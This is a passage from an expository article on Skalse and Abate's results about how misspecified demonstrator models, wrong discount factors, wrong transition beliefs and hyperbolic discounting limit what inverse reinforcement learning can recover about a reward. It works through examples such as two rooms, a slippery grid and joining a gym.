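for all pairs of rewards, where $d_\Pi$ is a distance between policies. Rewards that are far apart must produce policies that are clearly different. If two distant rewards produced nearly the same policy, a small deviation could make one look like the other.

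They then prove that if the distance between policies is Euclidean, no continuous model meets this condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. The problem arises when rewards are so small that the demonstrator is almost indifferent between actions. In the earlier pair of opposite rewards, staying in B earns 0.01 under the first and −0.01 under the second. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann demonstrator with the first reward moves from A 50.2% of the time and stays in B 50.5% of the time. With the second, it does so 50.0% and 49.8% of the time. The policies differ by less than one percentage point in each room, but the rewards are at the maximum distance of 1.

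Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't exclude such cases if size means the ordinary length of the reward. Adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards can give them any length without strengthening the demonstrator's preferences.

A minimum length for the canonical reward would exclude these pairs, but very large rewards also cause problems. If the true reward and the habit reward are both multiplied by 10, Boltzmann demonstrators with $\beta = 1$ almost never make mistakes under either. Their policies differ by about 0.01 percentage points, while the rewards are still 0.32 apart. If the canonical length has both a minimum and a maximum, a Boltzmann model in a finite environment meets the condition for some positive $\delta$, although that $\delta$ may be small. Demonstrations are most informative when the demonstrator makes mistakes often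 enough to be counted but still avoids most of them.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a learner can easily assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose the two-room demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, but the learner assumes $\gamma = 0.91$. One reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour gives 0.994 for staying in B, 0.006 for staying in A and 0 for moving. Its distance from the true reward is only 0.003.

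Many other rewards fit equally well, because the learner can't detect potential shaping that uses its assumed discount factor, $\gamma = 0.91$. For example, setting $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = -200$ subtracts 182 from the reward for going from A to B, adds 18 for each further step in B, and adds 200 for going back to A. An extra 18 at every later step is worth exactly 182 when discounted to the step from A to B, so the changes cancel.

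With the real discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for staying in B are worth only 162. Going to B and staying there therefore brings an unintended net penalty of 20, which outweighs the value of about 9 that staying in B otherwise has. Leaving B again doesn't help, since a reward of 200 one step later is worth only 180. An agent that optimises this reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ never leaves A and gets no true reward. This reward's distance from the true reward is 0.80.

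Skalse and Abate prove that if a demonstrator model is unaffected by potential shaping and the learner uses the wrong discount factor, the model isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference. All three standard models are unaffected by potential shaping, so the theorem applies to each of them.

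To see where the 0.5 comes from, let $P$ be a reward that consists only of shaping under the demonstrator's discount factor. All policies are equally good for the demonstrator under $P$, and also under $-P$, so it behaves the same way for both rewards. Suppose the learned reward is judged under a different discount factor. For a suitable $P$, some policies are then better than others, so $P$ and $-P$ rank policies in opposite orders and are at distance 1. The learner sees the same policy whether the true reward is $P$ or $-P$, so it learns the same reward in both cases. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

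In the two-room case, the result is judged by the demonstrator's own discount factor, so the argument is reversed, and the learner is the one who ignores some $P$. The learner can add any multiple of $P$ to a reward that fits, and a large enough multiple dominates the sum. The learned reward then points almost along $P$ or $-P$, and the true reward must be at least 0.5 from one of these.

### A wrong belief about the transitions

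A similar theorem, with redistribution in place of shaping, covers learners that use the wrong transition probabilities. If redistribution doesn't change the behaviour that the demonstrator model predicts, any error in the probabilities rules out $\epsilon$-robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5, even an error in only one action in one state.

Suppose the learner thinks the door opens 75% of the time, when it really opens 80% of the time. It may add a reward of −50 for getting through the door from A and 150 for finding it stuck. The learner calculates that these average to zero, but they really average to −10 per attempt, and an agent that optimises the learned reward stays in A. The agent acts in the same rooms where the learner watched the demonstrator, so the error comes only from the learner's mistaken belief about the door.

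Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves directly right or along either right-hand diagonal, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another could give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. But if the floor isn't slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

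More sophisticated demonstrator models are unlikely to avoid the problem. Redistribution does not change the output of any model that computes behaviour from the optimal Q-function, even one trained on data.

### How much weight should the worst case carry?

These theorems cover every possible true reward and every reward that fits, however strange. As the error in the discount factor shrinks, it takes larger rewards to cause a failure. If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.9001 instead of 0.91, a similar failure would have required a potential of about −20,000 in B.

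Few people would accept a reward function with numbers like these. If the learner in the two rooms knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 puts the learned reward at most 0.01 from the true one. The theorems show that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't by itself guarantee an accurate reward, but a typical learner with one may still be close.

Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, and a model may be robust to a wrong discount factor. A restriction can also be probabilistic. If 99% of demonstrators have rewards in some class, the learner always chooses from that class, and the model is robust within it, the learner will be right at least 99% of the time.

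The restriction must hold for the true reward as well as the learned one, though. A learner that merely prefers simple rewards doesn't get the same guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove that under the exact definition, how the learner chooses among rewards that fit doesn't affect whether a model is robust. Under the distance version, the choice can help a little, because the learner can pick a reward in the middle of those that fit. But if two of those rewards are at distance 1, any reward it picks is at least 0.5 from one of them.

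Another response is to improve the demonstrator model. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan with more encouraging results than the worst-case theorems. Wrong models of human behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

Learning both the reward and the demonstrator model from the same behaviour is harder. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate the two. An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative, and explaining the behaviour the second way is hardly more complicated. The observer needs other evidence of what the demonstrator wants or how it makes mistakes.

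### Demonstrators who change their minds

Every model so far gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, often describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what such people's behaviour can reveal about their reward functions.

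One example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the task. With $k = 1$, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

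Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. With any other kind, "optimal" could mean sticking to the original plan, joining and then going home, or foreseeing the change of mind and never joining. Skalse and Abate therefore define three noisy models of these demonstrators. They mostly study tasks that are certain to end, because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that the total reward of an endless task can be infinite.

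An observer who assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting would misread someone who joins and then goes home. Under that assumption, joining can be optimal for this person only if joining itself has a reward of at least 0, so the observer would conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for an unused membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right model, IRL can't, in general, determine the correct optimal policy for demonstrators who don't discount exponentially. In the gym example, suppose the observer knows that the person discounts hyperbolically, makes a new plan at every step without foreseeing any change of mind, and chooses with Boltzmann noise. Compare the original person with someone who gets 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 from the benefits. At the start, both value joining 1 more than going home, and after joining, both value exercising 1 less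 than going home. Their choices have the same probabilities at every step, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. But at the start, the first person's best plan is to join and exercise, while the second's is to join and go straight home. An assistant meant to help with the plan they made at the start can't tell from their behaviour whether to encourage them to exercise.
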